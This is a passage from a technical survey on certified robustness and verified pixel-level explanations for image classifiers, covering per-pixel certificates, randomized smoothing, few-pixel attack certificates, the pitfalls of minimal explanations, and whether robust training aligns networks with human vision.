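Liu and colleagues drew each pixel's limit on a map of the image. They trained two small networks to tell a 1 from a 7, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. The ordinary network's maps look like noise. In the adversarially trained network's maps, the limits are tightest in the upper middle, where a 7 has the horizontal stroke that people use to tell it from a 1. They are loose along the vertical stroke, which both digits share. When the image is a 1, the tight limits fall on blank pixels, as did some of the pixels in VeriX's explanations of digits.

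Liu and colleagues also found that a network's limits have nearly the same shape for every picture. They treated each picture's limits as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of pictures, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For the MNIST networks with 300 units per layer, the average similarity was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after robust training, compared with about 0.75 for random vectors of the same length. The lowest similarity for any pair was 0.504 for the ordinary network and 0.910 for the robust one. They conclude that some pixels are consistently more robust than others regardless of the picture, and suggest using the common shape to measure each pixel's robustness.

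If that is right, a map depends on the task as much as on the picture. When the only classes are 1 and 7, the pixels that matter on average are where the two digits differ, so the map highlights the stroke that people use to tell them apart. With ten classes there is no such stroke, and later work found that the maps of similar networks look quite different.

### Separate limits for brightening and darkening

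The box limits increases and decreases equally, although one is often riskier than the other. Suppose a classifier takes a single input between 0 and 1, and outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.5 and 1 for inputs above 0.5. At the input 0.3, a symmetric limit can be at most 0.2, which covers the range from 0.1 to 0.5. Separate limits for the two directions let the certificate cover the whole range from 0 to 0.5.

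In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues present Amoeba, a program that finds separate darkening and brightening limits for every pixel. It uses interval bounds and the same augmented Lagrangian method to maximise the product of the box's sides, each of which is the sum of a pixel's two limits. For a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, the mean was 1.33 times that of the non-uniform certificate and 1.41 times that of the uniform one. Amoeba took little extra time. On one MNIST network, it took 1.51 seconds per picture, compared with 1.41 for a non-uniform certificate and 1.26 for a uniform one.

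Li and colleagues point out that a factor of 1.33 per pixel multiplies the volume by 1.33⁷⁸⁴, which is more than 10⁹⁷. The factor per pixel is more informative, because the total mostly reflects the number of pixels. Their optimisation problem also doesn't keep pixel values between black and white. A pixel that is already black could gain a large darkening limit that no real picture can use, so the figures may overstate the gain.

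Separate limits for brightening and darkening a pixel also show which direction of change matters more. If the darkening limit is smaller, the predicted class depends on that pixel being bright. Li and colleagues map the brightening limit minus the darkening limit. For one T-shirt picture and a robust network, the difference was positive over the body of the shirt and negative where long sleeves would end. The prediction therefore depends on the shirt's body being there and the lower sleeves being absent, which is also how a person would tell a T-shirt from a pullover.

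Maps of the total width were less reassuring. For the robust fully connected networks, every digit produced the same ellipse of tight limits, and every item of clothing, even a boot, produced the outline of a coat. Convolutional networks did better after robust training, and their maps showed the outline of the particular 7 or boot in the picture.

These maps led Li and colleagues to dispute the claim that the limits have similar shapes across pictures. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the large entries of a vector, while the pixels that matter most tend to have small limits, so two maps can differ at those pixels and still have a similarity above 0.9. They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much must be moved, and how far, to turn one map into the other. For comparison, MNIST pictures of different digits are 0.045 apart on average. For the fully connected network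 with 500 units per layer, robust training reduced the distance between maps from 0.0451 to 0.0261, in line with the earlier finding. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, it increased the distance from 0.0343 to 0.0573. Limits that vary little between pictures therefore seem to be a property of fully connected networks, not of robust training in general.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the pixels with tight limits are the ones an attacker would want to change. They ran a standard attack on LeNet but let it change only a selection of the pixels with the tightest limits.

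| Attack on LeNet (MNIST) | Pixels changed | Sum of all changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 415 | 28.8 | 2.22 |
| Tightest pixels by non-uniform limits | 73 | 22.7 | 2.79 |
| Tightest pixels by Amoeba's limits | 57 | 19.5 | 3.04 |

All three versions fooled the network on every picture. An attacker can succeed by changing about an eighth of the pixels if the certificate picks them, although each of those pixels has to change more and the straight-line distance grows. The comparison does not include an attack on the same number of randomly chosen pixels, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction comes from the choice of pixels and how much from limiting their number. Selecting pixels this way helped little or not at all in attacks that cap the change to each pixel.

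### Ellipsoids from unequal noise

Bounds like these become loose on large networks, where randomized smoothing still works. Equally strong noise on every pixel certifies a ball. To certify an ellipsoid, a program adds noise of strength σᵢ to pixel i. If it then measures each pixel in units of its own σᵢ, the noise is equal again and the usual formula applies. In the original units, the smoothed answer cannot change as long as

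Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² < R²,

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and R is the usual radius, calculated with σ = 1. In the two-pixel example, equal noise certifies a circle with radius 0.243 and area 0.18. With σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.4, about 96% of the noisy copies get the answer A, and the safe region is an ellipse that reaches 0.18 in the first pixel and 0.71 in the second. Its area is 0.39, more than twice that of the circle, though part of it lies beyond black and white.

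ANCER, a method by Eiras and colleagues, chooses the noise separately for each picture to maximize the volume of the certified region. Each certificate covers only the classifier that uses the original picture's noise, but an altered picture would get its own noise levels. A system that adapts the noise must therefore ensure that certified regions with different labels don't overlap.

The shape of the certified region can also come from knowledge about attackers instead of from the network. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for malware, credit applications and spam accounts. For example, an app that tracks people has to request access to the phone's location, so an attacker cannot remove that feature and a certificate need not cover its removal. The paper limits the change δ by ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω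 encodes which features can change and which tend to change together. It adapts both smoothing and bound-based certificates to this set. In attacks on real malware files, every network trained with such limits withstood more attacks than one trained with uniform limits.

Erdemir and colleagues decide before training how much change the network should withstand. One of their rules gives the largest limits to the features that best predict the label, because an attack on those features would do the most harm. The limits of Liu and colleagues measure how much change a finished network does withstand, which is why the result for the 1 and the 7 can look like the reverse.

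### Scores for regions

People describe pictures in terms of parts, so one number for a whole region may be easier to use than 784 numbers for pixels. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) divide a picture into non-overlapping segments and set up a two-player game. The first player picks a segment, and the second changes pixels inside it, trying to reach an adversarial example with as little total change as possible. If the first player helps, the result is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, with changes allowed anywhere in the picture. If the first player picks segments that make the task as hard as possible, the result is what Wu and colleagues call *feature robustness*.

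One illustration uses a picture of a cat divided into four segments: the sky, the cat, the trees and the grass. An attacker who can change any pixel needs to change two to change the classification. An attacker confined to one segment needs three in the sky or the cat, four in the trees, or five in the grass. A defender who could confine all changes to the grass would be safe against an attacker who can change four pixels, but no choice of segment helps against one who can change seven.

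The guarantee relies on Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the network's confidence in a class changes by at most a constant ħ times the distance between two pictures. If the top class leads the second by g at some picture, and their constants are ħ₁ and ħ₂, no picture closer than g/(ħ₁ + ħ₂) can have the second class's label. A program can therefore check a grid of altered pictures with spacing τ, and the result also covers every picture in between if τ is small enough. For straight-line distance, the error is at most ½√n · τ, where n is the number of input features. For a digit with 784 pixels, this is 14τ, so an error of 0.1 requires about 140 steps per pixel.

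A grid this fine has far too many points to check, so the program, DeepGame, computes upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A random tree search looks for adversarial examples, each of which gives an upper bound, and a systematic search gives a lower bound. For one handwritten 4, the bounds were 2.84 and 0.012, which differ by a factor of more than 200. Some rounds of the search took hours.

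The game was more informative about segments. Wu and colleagues divided a small photograph of a ship into ten segments, ranked by how strongly the network reacts to them. The top segments roughly traced the ship's silhouette, and changing a single input feature in any of the first three could flip the label. After three rounds, the most robust segment had an upper limit of 1.75, so an attacker could succeed in every segment at any larger distance. For a "speed limit 70" sign, the random search found no adversarial example in at least one segment, but this does not prove that none exists there.

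EVA, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses verified bounds to score the importance of an image region. (It is unrelated to the glimpse-based classifier of the same name.) A verifier bounds how far a wrong class could overtake the right one when every pixel can vary within ε. It then repeats the calculation with the region held fixed, and the drop in the bound is the region's importance. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.25, the classifier's lowest possible score is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so B can overtake A by 0.25. If the first pixel is fixed, A stays ahead by at least 0.75, so the bound drops by 1. If the second is fixed, the lowest score is exactly 0, so the bound drops by 0.25. These importance scores are proportional to the pixels' weights.

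The bounds account for every change in the set, but the score is not a certificate because it is the difference between two upper bounds. Either bound may be loose, which can make a region look more or less important than it is.

### Voting among networks that see different pixels

All of these limits assume that an attacker spreads small changes over many pixels. An attacker may instead change a few pixels completely, and a sticker or a few dead sensor elements can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues tested the classifier that won a traffic-light recognition competition. Its input has 37,632 numbers, and changing fewer than five of them on average changed its answer. In one photograph, changing a single pixel made it classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

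A certificate against such attacks guarantees that the prediction stays the same if at most a given number of pixels change, whatever their new values. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, obtain one through feature partition aggregation, which divides the pixels among T networks so that each pixel belongs to exactly one network. Each network trains and predicts using only its own pixels, with the others set to 0, and the most common prediction is the final output.

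Changing a pixel can alter only one network's vote. If that network switches from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. The answer is therefore safe if the number of changed pixels is at most half the lead. If 70 networks vote "ship" and 20 vote "truck", an attacker needs to change more than 25 pixels to change the answer. The guarantee also covers tampering with the training pictures, because a network whose pixels are unchanged learns the same thing as before.

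In simple voting, networks that favour a third class do not add to the winner's lead, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off between the top two classes. Suppose four networks vote for cat, cat, dog and ship. Changing one vote from cat to dog would make dog win, so simple voting cannot certify the prediction against even one changed pixel. If the network that voted for ship prefers cat to dog, cat wins the run-off by three votes to one. Switching one vote can then only produce a tie, which cat wins if it comes first in the list of classes. The certificate must also show that the attacker cannot push cat out of the top two in the first round.

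They compared the method with randomized ablation, a method related to smoothing that classifies up to 100,000 copies of a picture, each showing only a few random pixels. The median in the table counts wrong answers as failures, so a median of 13 means that for at least half of all test pictures, the answer is right and no change to 13 pixels can alter it.

| | Median certified pixels | Accuracy | Seconds per certificate |
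|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, voting with run-off | 13 | 62.4% | 0.0073 |
| CIFAR-10, randomized ablation | 10 | 64.7% | 5.4 |
| MNIST, voting with run-off | 12 | 87.2% | 0.0029 |
| MNIST, randomized ablation | 10 | 93.1% | 0.68 |

When the voting method is also tuned for a median of only 10 pixels, its accuracy rises to 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST, higher than randomized ablation on both.

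With 180 networks, 41.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures were certified to stay correctly classified when any 24 pixels change, however those pixels are arranged. Defences built for a single rectangular patch certify from 0% to 72.7% of pictures, depending on the patch's shape.

The design lowers accuracy to 62.4%, far below the 95.3% of Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network. With 115 networks, each member receives about nine of the 1,024 pixels, spaced evenly across the picture, so no member can recognise a wing or an ear. The design achieves robustness by spreading the decision over the whole picture, which is nearly the opposite of how people use a few telling parts.

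### Counting changed pixels in an ordinary network

Proving the same kind of certificate for an ordinary network is harder, because a digit image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking them one by one. It uses linear bounds like those described earlier to find a lower bound on the winning class's lead, then calculates the most that changing each pixel could lower that bound. If an attacker may change k pixels, the worst total reduction is the sum of the k largest of these amounts.

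Taken over the whole picture, this bound is usually too loose, so FocusBranch splits the problem into cases. Each case consists of a set of focus pixels S and a number l, and covers all altered pictures with at most k − l changed pixels outside S. Suppose the lead is 12, the attacker may change four of eight pixels, and the contributions are as follows:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
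| Contribution | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The four largest contributions add up to 14, so the proof fails. If at most two changed pixels lie outside S = {1, 3, 7, 8}, the worst choice is pixels 1 and 7 from S plus pixels 2 and 4, whose contributions add up to 11. The lead stays at 1 or more, so FocusBranch can close this case. The combination that makes the proof fail, pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, belongs to another case, which needs further work. The gain in practice is larger than in this example, because a smaller case also narrows the range of values inside the network, which makes the linear bounds tighter.

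FocusBranch splits an unproved case in one of two ways. It can assume that one more pixel is among the changed ones and create a separate case for each candidate, or it can replace S with smaller groups chosen so that every combination of l pixels from S lies within at least one group. For example, with l = 2, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover every pair in {1, 3, 7, 8}. Before it starts, the program samples cases of different kinds to estimate which plan will finish soonest. If all k changed pixels are known and the bound still fails, an exact solver either proves the case or returns an adversarial example, so the method is complete given enough time.

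Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks, mostly with 100 pictures each and half an hour per picture. They first ran an attack and left out the pictures for which it found an adversarial example.

| Pixels an attacker may change | Pictures left to prove | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 |

At five pixels, the best earlier verifier proved 375 of the 740 cases, and its predecessor proved 100. Both ways of splitting contribute to FocusBranch's results. On one network with 70 cases, it proved 61 using both, 56 using only groups, and 49 when it could only add pixels one at a time.

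The 740 cases exclude pictures for which the attack had already found adversarial examples, since no certificate was possible for them. In the eleven networks tested at five pixels, these made up about 30% of the pictures that the networks labelled correctly. Almost all the tests also used small greyscale pictures. On the largest network, with 34,688 units, Deng and colleagues tried ten digits at three pixels and proved eight of the nine possible cases. For colour photographs, they tested one CIFAR-10 network, also at three pixels, and proved four of five cases.

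## Whether a certificate for a pixel shows what the network relies on

Even when every proof is correct, proving that a pixel may change does not necessarily mean that the network ignores it, and a tight limit on the change does not necessarily mean that the network depends on it. Liu and colleagues made both inferences when they concluded that robust networks rely on fewer pixels.

### Two pixels that do the same job

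Suppose a classifier takes two pixels as input and answers A if the larger value exceeds 0.5, and B otherwise. Both pixels are white, with the value 1. Either pixel alone can take any value without changing the answer, because the other still exceeds 0.5. But if both drop to 0.5 or below, the answer becomes B, so the classifier relies on both pixels.

VeriX frees pixels one at a time, so its result here depends on which pixel it tests first. Let ε be 1, so that a freed pixel may take any value. If VeriX starts with pixel 1, the verifier finds a proof and VeriX frees the pixel. It then tests pixel 2 with pixel 1 free, and the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0), so pixel 2 stays fixed and the explanation is {2}. Starting with pixel 2 gives {1}. Both explanations are valid and minimal, yet each leaves out a pixel that matters as much as the one it contains.

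A certificate with a separate limit for each pixel has the same problem. Here it is valid as long as at least one of the two limits is below 0.5. Equal limits of just under 0.5 cover a quarter of all possible two-pixel pictures. A program that maximises volume would give one pixel the whole range and the other a limit of just under 0.5, which covers half of them. A map of these limits would suggest that only one pixel matters, although the classifier treats both the same way.

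A tight limit can also mislead because the verifier is weak. Suppose two hidden units both output the value of a pixel x, and the score is 0.3 plus one unit minus the other. The pixel cancels out, so it has no effect. Interval bounds treat the two units as if they could vary separately. At x = 0.5 they give a lowest score of

0.3 + (0.5 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.3 − 2ε,

and so a limit of 0.15 for a pixel that cannot change anything.

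To avoid this error, De Palma and colleagues separate the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from those it could not decide. Their example is a handwritten digit and a network of about 230,000 ReLUs, at ε = 0.25. The set of pixels that the proofs could not free is too large to mean much, but the counterexamples show a recognizable change from one digit to another.

### Many explanations for one answer

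Durand (2025) notes in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* that the number of minimal explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, suppose all 784 pixels of a digit image are white and the classifier answers A if at least 392 of them exceed 0.5. Any 392 pixels then form a minimal explanation, and there are about 10²³⁴ ways to choose them. These explanations are all the same size, so looking for the smallest one doesn't help. Finding the smallest explanation for a general network is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, and such problems are believed to be harder than those in NP.

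It is more informative to ask whether a pixel occurs in at least one minimal explanation, or in all of them. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) studies both questions, partly because an auditor may want to know whether a sensitive feature occurs in any explanation. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) calls a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one explanation and *necessary* if it belongs to all. In the two-pixel example, both pixels are relevant and neither is necessary. A third pixel that the classifier did not use would be neither relevant nor necessary.

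By these definitions, if a complete verifier keeps a pixel in a minimal explanation, the pixel is relevant and the network relies on it within ε. If the verifier frees a pixel, that pixel may still belong to another explanation, so a single run cannot show that the network ignores it.

Necessity is easier to check. A pixel is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the network's answer, so one test per pixel is enough.

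### Sufficient pixels and necessary pixels

Real images contain redundancy too. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines a classifier that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. For each scan, a program searched for a small *sufficient* set of pixels, which preserves the classifier's output when reference values replace all the other pixels. It also searched for a small *necessary* set, whose replacement brings the output down to the level for a reference image. (Here "necessary" describes a whole set, not a pixel that occurs in every explanation.)

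In scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient set marked one or two of them but never all. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, it covered only the left side, while the necessary set covered both. One haemorrhage is enough for a positive answer, just as one bright pixel is enough in the example above. A radiologist who took the sufficient set to show everything the classifier had detected would wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed the bleeding on the right.

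The same paper tests a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient set covered only the mouth. When a generative model redrew the mouth and kept everything else, it consistently drew another smile, and the classifier's answer stayed the same. The necessary set added mainly the dimples and eyes, and when the generative model redrew that larger area, half of the new faces had no smile. The generative model may draw a smile because dimples usually come with one, so this is weaker evidence about the classifier than the CT result. Neither experiment certifies anything, because the sets come from an approximate search.

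*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* reports that, on average, about 4% of an image was enough to reproduce the network's label, while reproducing its original confidence as well took about 53%. The paper's program, ReX, finds these pixels by setting pixels to 0 and checking which ones are enough. Ranking pixels by LIME's scores instead of ReX's own raised the first figure to 14% but barely changed the second, which was 54%.

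A set of pixels that is sufficient on its own can also stop being sufficient when more of the original image is restored. For a photograph of a ladybird, ReX found a small set that gave the right label, but restoring at most 20 more original pixels changed the label to a young newt. This cannot happen with a robust explanation, because its guarantee covers every allowed value of the other pixels, including their original values. Adding pixels to it therefore always leaves a valid explanation.

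### When every pixel is free

Whether a pixel counts as relevant also depends on ε. In Wu, Wu and Barrett's example of a handwritten 0, VeriX has to keep some pixels fixed when ε is 5% of the brightness range. When ε is 1%, it frees every pixel, so the explanation is empty.

Lowering ε can replace one pixel in the explanation with another. Suppose VeriX tests pixel 1 first on the earlier classifier with the score 4x₁ + x₂ − 3, where the margin is 1. At ε = 0.3, changing pixel 1 alone can lower the score by 1.2, so VeriX keeps it fixed and frees pixel 2. At ε = 0.22, changing pixel 1 alone can lower the score by only 0.88, so VeriX frees it. Changing both can lower the score by 1.1, so pixel 2 stays fixed. Below ε = 0.2, VeriX frees both. The explanation therefore goes from {1} to {2} to empty, although pixel 1's weight is always four times pixel 2's.

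Any picture with an ordinary uniform certificate at ε has an empty explanation at ε, so the more robust a network is, the less its explanations reveal. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* notes that researchers commonly treat smaller explanations as better. By that standard an empty explanation is the best possible, yet it doesn't show which pixels led to the label. Wu, Wu and Barrett consider such a picture to have no valid explanation and to need a larger ε.

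The paradox also makes explanation sizes hard to compare between networks. A later version of VeriX found smaller explanations for a digit network after adversarial training, but Durand points out that this network was certifiably robust on more than half of the pictures. Part of the reduction may therefore come from pictures whose explanations are empty.

ViTaX's sets contain the pixels that may vary, so an empty set instead indicates a fragile network. According to Wang and colleagues, ViTaX returns an empty set only if changing just the most sensitive pixel breaks the guarantee.

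### Training networks to leave something to explain

A smaller ε makes proofs easier but can leave fewer pictures that count as explainable. Durand tested this on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, counting a picture as explainable only if the verifier freed at least one pixel and an attack found an adversarial example within ε. The adversarial example guarantees that the explanation is not empty. At ε = 1/255, 174 of 300 pictures were explainable, and the verifier freed 210 of the 1,024 pixels on average. At a quarter of that ε, it freed 747 pixels on average, but only 40 pictures were explainable.

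Durand's remedy is *feature subset certified training*, which trains a network to be robust to changes in only the unimportant pixels of each training picture, to make those pixels easy to free. The network first trains normally for ten passes through the data. The program then computes the gradient of the right class's score for every training picture and picks the 5% or 20% of pixels with the smallest gradients. From then on, the network trains against the worst allowed change to those pixels, with the other pixels fixed, using a loss that combines an attack with interval bounds.

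The table gives CIFAR-10 results for explanations at ε = 4/255. The ε in the first column is the one used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Explainable pictures (of 300) | Pixels freed (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.31% | 299 | 20 |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 88.82% | 183 | 112 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 82.67% | 120 | 234 |
| Certified, all pixels, 0.25/255 | 88.14% | 257 | 241 |
| Certified, all pixels, 0.5/255 | 87.19% | 224 | 326 |
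| Certified, subset of pixels, 2/255 | 88.87% | 294 | 140 |

Feature subset training keeps nearly every picture explainable and lowers accuracy by about 1.4 points. It did better on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. For explanations at ε = 8/255, it freed 684 of 4,096 pixels, more than any other training method, and 998 of 1,000 pictures were explainable. But its accuracy there was 44.49%, compared with 54.80% for ordinary training.

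Freeing 140 of 1,024 pixels still leaves an explanation of 884 pixels, or 86% of the image, and on TinyImageNet about 83% remains. The verifier is incomplete, so many of these pixels may remain only because it could not free them. Durand also reports that attacks restricted to the freed pixels plus one more found no counterexamples, so nobody has shown that the network depends on any particular remaining pixel.

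A more basic limit is that the remedy produces a new network that is easier to explain, so it cannot reveal what an existing network relies on. The remedy also uses gradients to choose which pixels to make robust, and gradients are the kind of heuristic that proofs were supposed to replace.

### Evidence that tight limits reflect real dependence

Tight limits can still be informative. If changing one pixel flips the answer, any sound certificate must give that pixel a limit smaller than the change, so the tight limit reflects the network and not just the method. If pixels may take any value, such a pixel is also necessary, because every explanation must fix it.

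Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, looked for pixels of this kind on objects and in backgrounds. They separated the two regions with segmentation programs and checked the results by eye. They then searched for one pixel and one new colour that would make the network mislabel the picture, using an evolutionary search that starts with 400 candidate changes and repeatedly combines the best ones. They used 500 pictures for each CIFAR-10 network and 420 for each ImageNet network.

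| Network | Any pixel | Object pixels only | Background pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Restricting the attack to the object hardly reduced its success, while restricting it to the background reduced success by roughly 40% to 75%. So the pixels these networks most clearly depend on are mostly where people would look. The background still matters, though. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the search found a decisive background pixel in nearly a fifth of the pictures.

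The ImageNet counts are small, and ResNet-50's 1.0% success rate represents four pictures. The rates also don't account for region size, although a larger region gives the attacker more pixels to choose from. A failed search doesn't prove that no pixel would work.

These networks are also old, and the pattern may not carry over to newer ones. Linsley, Feng and colleagues found that as networks became more accurate, small changes spread over many pixels fell further from the parts people mark. Their attack was different, so both results can be right.

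The limits give more direct support. Li, Ji and colleagues fooled a digit-recognition network by changing only pixels with tight limits, although they did not compare these with randomly chosen pixels.

### Better orders and several values of ε

Researchers who build verified explanations have two main answers to the problems with order and ε. For the order, Wu, Wu and Barrett use VeriX's sensitivity ranking, which starts with the pixels that affect the score least. In the example with weights 4 and 1, pixel 2 comes first, and the explanation is then {1} at both ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.22, so it keeps the pixel with the larger weight, as one would hope.

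They compared the sensitivity order with 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and it almost always gave a smaller explanation. In the larger comparison, explanations for digits averaged 180.6 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294.2 with a random order. For traffic signs, where ε was ten times smaller, the averages were closer, at 357.0 and 383.5.

Ranking pixels by sensitivity cannot solve the redundancy problem, because sensitivity is measured by changing one pixel at a time. Both pixels in the larger-of-two classifier get a sensitivity of zero, the same as a pixel the classifier does not use.

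The sensitivity order may not be the best in practice either. Durand compared four orders on the same CIFAR-10 network, trained for certification, at ε = 4/255. The sensitivity order freed 178 pixels on average, while an order based on the coefficients of the network's linear bounds freed 326. If we assumed that the network ignores the freed pixels, we would count almost twice as many ignored pixels with the second order as with the first.

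Because the set of free pixels depends on ε, a map can show the results for several values at once. For the handwritten 0, Wu, Wu and Barrett draw a colour map in which dark blue marks pixels that VeriX can free even when they may take any value. Lighter colours mark pixels that it can free only at a smaller ε, down to 5%, and the brightest pixels have to stay fixed even at 5%. The outline of the 0 is visible in the map. Pixels proven free together at one ε stay free together at any smaller one, so a map can keep each set and add to it as ε falls. If each ε is run separately, the set at a smaller ε may not contain the set at a larger one. In the example with weights 4 and 1, testing pixel 1 first frees pixel 2 at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 0.22.

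A colour map shows much more than a single explanation, and it avoids the empty case if the scale includes a large enough ε. However, it still depends on the order in which pixels are tested. For the larger-of-two classifier, one pixel would appear in dark blue and the other as free only below 0.5, the same lopsided result that the volume-maximising certificate gives.

### Testing the methods on networks with known answers

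To find out how often these errors occur, researchers could build networks whose use of each pixel they already know, and check whether the certificates recover it. Some pixels could be decisive on their own, and others could come in redundant pairs. The networks could also include unused pixels whose effects cancel out, to test whether a tight limit on a pixel shows that the network relies on it. Unused pixels with zero weights would be too easy a test, because even interval bounds would let them vary freely.

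Some suitable networks already exist. The verification competition includes networks built from logic formulas, though it uses them to check whether verifiers give correct answers. The voting classifier by Hammoudeh and Lowd is a large-scale version of the two-pixel example, since every pixel affects the vote but no single pixel can overturn a large lead.

One could run VeriX on such networks with many different pixel orders and count how often it keeps each pixel. In the two-pixel example, random orders would keep each pixel about half the time, and VeriX would never keep a pixel whose effect cancels out if its verifier is complete. At about 157 seconds per order, 100 random orders would take more than four hours for a single digit. If the pixels kept in at least one run match the ones the builders made the network rely on, the same procedure would be reasonable evidence about a trained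 network of similar size. If they don't, a freed pixel on an ordinary network shows only that the other pixels were enough.

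## Whether robust training makes networks use the regions people use

Robust training teaches a network to keep its answer when every pixel changes slightly, as people already do. There is some evidence that this brings networks closer to human vision. Some studies find that a robust network's gradient maps look like the object in the picture, and others find that changes that alter the network's answers also alter people's. But a network could have both properties and still rely on the background, and most of the direct evidence on backgrounds suggests that robust training makes networks use them more.

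### Recognisable gradients

For an ordinary network, a map of how the loss changes with each pixel looks like noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that after adversarial training the same map follows edges and other parts a person would notice. They also attacked the networks with changes 40 to 50 times larger than those used in training on ImageNet photographs. The altered pictures for robust networks often looked like another class, while those for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

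Tsipras and colleagues base their explanation on an invented data set. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 others each predict it correctly only about 51% of the time. A classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average and make the classifier almost always wrong. The attack cannot reverse the strong feature, so robust training makes the classifier use that feature, and accuracy falls to 95%. They prove that on such data any classifier with 99% accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

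Robust training may not make a network use the object itself, because a feature can withstand tiny pixel changes without being part of the object. The water behind a drake, for example, agrees with the label most of the time, and a tiny change to the pixels cannot remove it. Some expect robust networks to be closer to human vision because people also ignore tiny changes, but this similarity doesn't ensure that the networks use the same regions people use.

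Recognisable gradients are not peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomized smoothing as well. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, trace them to smoothness. A change of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the size of the gradient, so adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on large gradients:

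L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇L(x, y)‖.

In their pictures, such a penalty is enough to make the changes recognisable. They avoid the word "interpretable" because they are not sure that a recognisable gradient explains the network's decision.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain that the penalty first removes a classifier's sensitivity to directions in which natural pictures don't vary. Natural pictures vary along far fewer directions than there are pixels. The classifier needs to respond to some of those directions to tell the classes apart, so losing that sensitivity would lower its accuracy, but losing sensitivity to the other directions would not. The remaining gradient therefore lies along directions in which real pictures differ, and it looks like part of a picture.

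Srinivas and colleagues tested this with small networks on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They measured how recognisable a gradient was by comparing it with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more typical of its class. As training got stronger, the similarity rose and then fell. Past the peak, networks also became insensitive to differences between real pictures, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

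They also added the letter "A", which was unrelated to the label, to pictures of handwritten digits to test whether a robust network ignores irrelevant parts. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the "A" than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This is good evidence that robust training suppresses useless regions, but it may not apply to backgrounds that help predict the label. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when there are many diverse classes, every part of the picture may be related to the label, so even an ideal classifier's gradient could highlight the background.

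*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, reports that claims that robust networks resemble people rested mostly on visualisations. In a typical example from Mouton and colleagues, a robust classifier's map of a CT slice centres on the anatomy around the kidney, while an ordinary classifier's map looks like noise. The ClickMe comparison described earlier, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched human maps best, is stronger evidence because it uses many pictures and a numerical score. To find out how much of that match comes from robust training, researchers would have to train several designs with and without it and score both versions of each on the same photographs.

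In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse effect. They trained classifiers directly to have recognisable gradients and found that the classifiers became harder to fool, as networks trained on human importance maps did.

### Which parts of a picture a proof depends on

A gradient describes a network's behaviour at one picture, while a robustness proof covers every allowed version of that picture. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) looked for the parts of the picture that matter most to such a proof.

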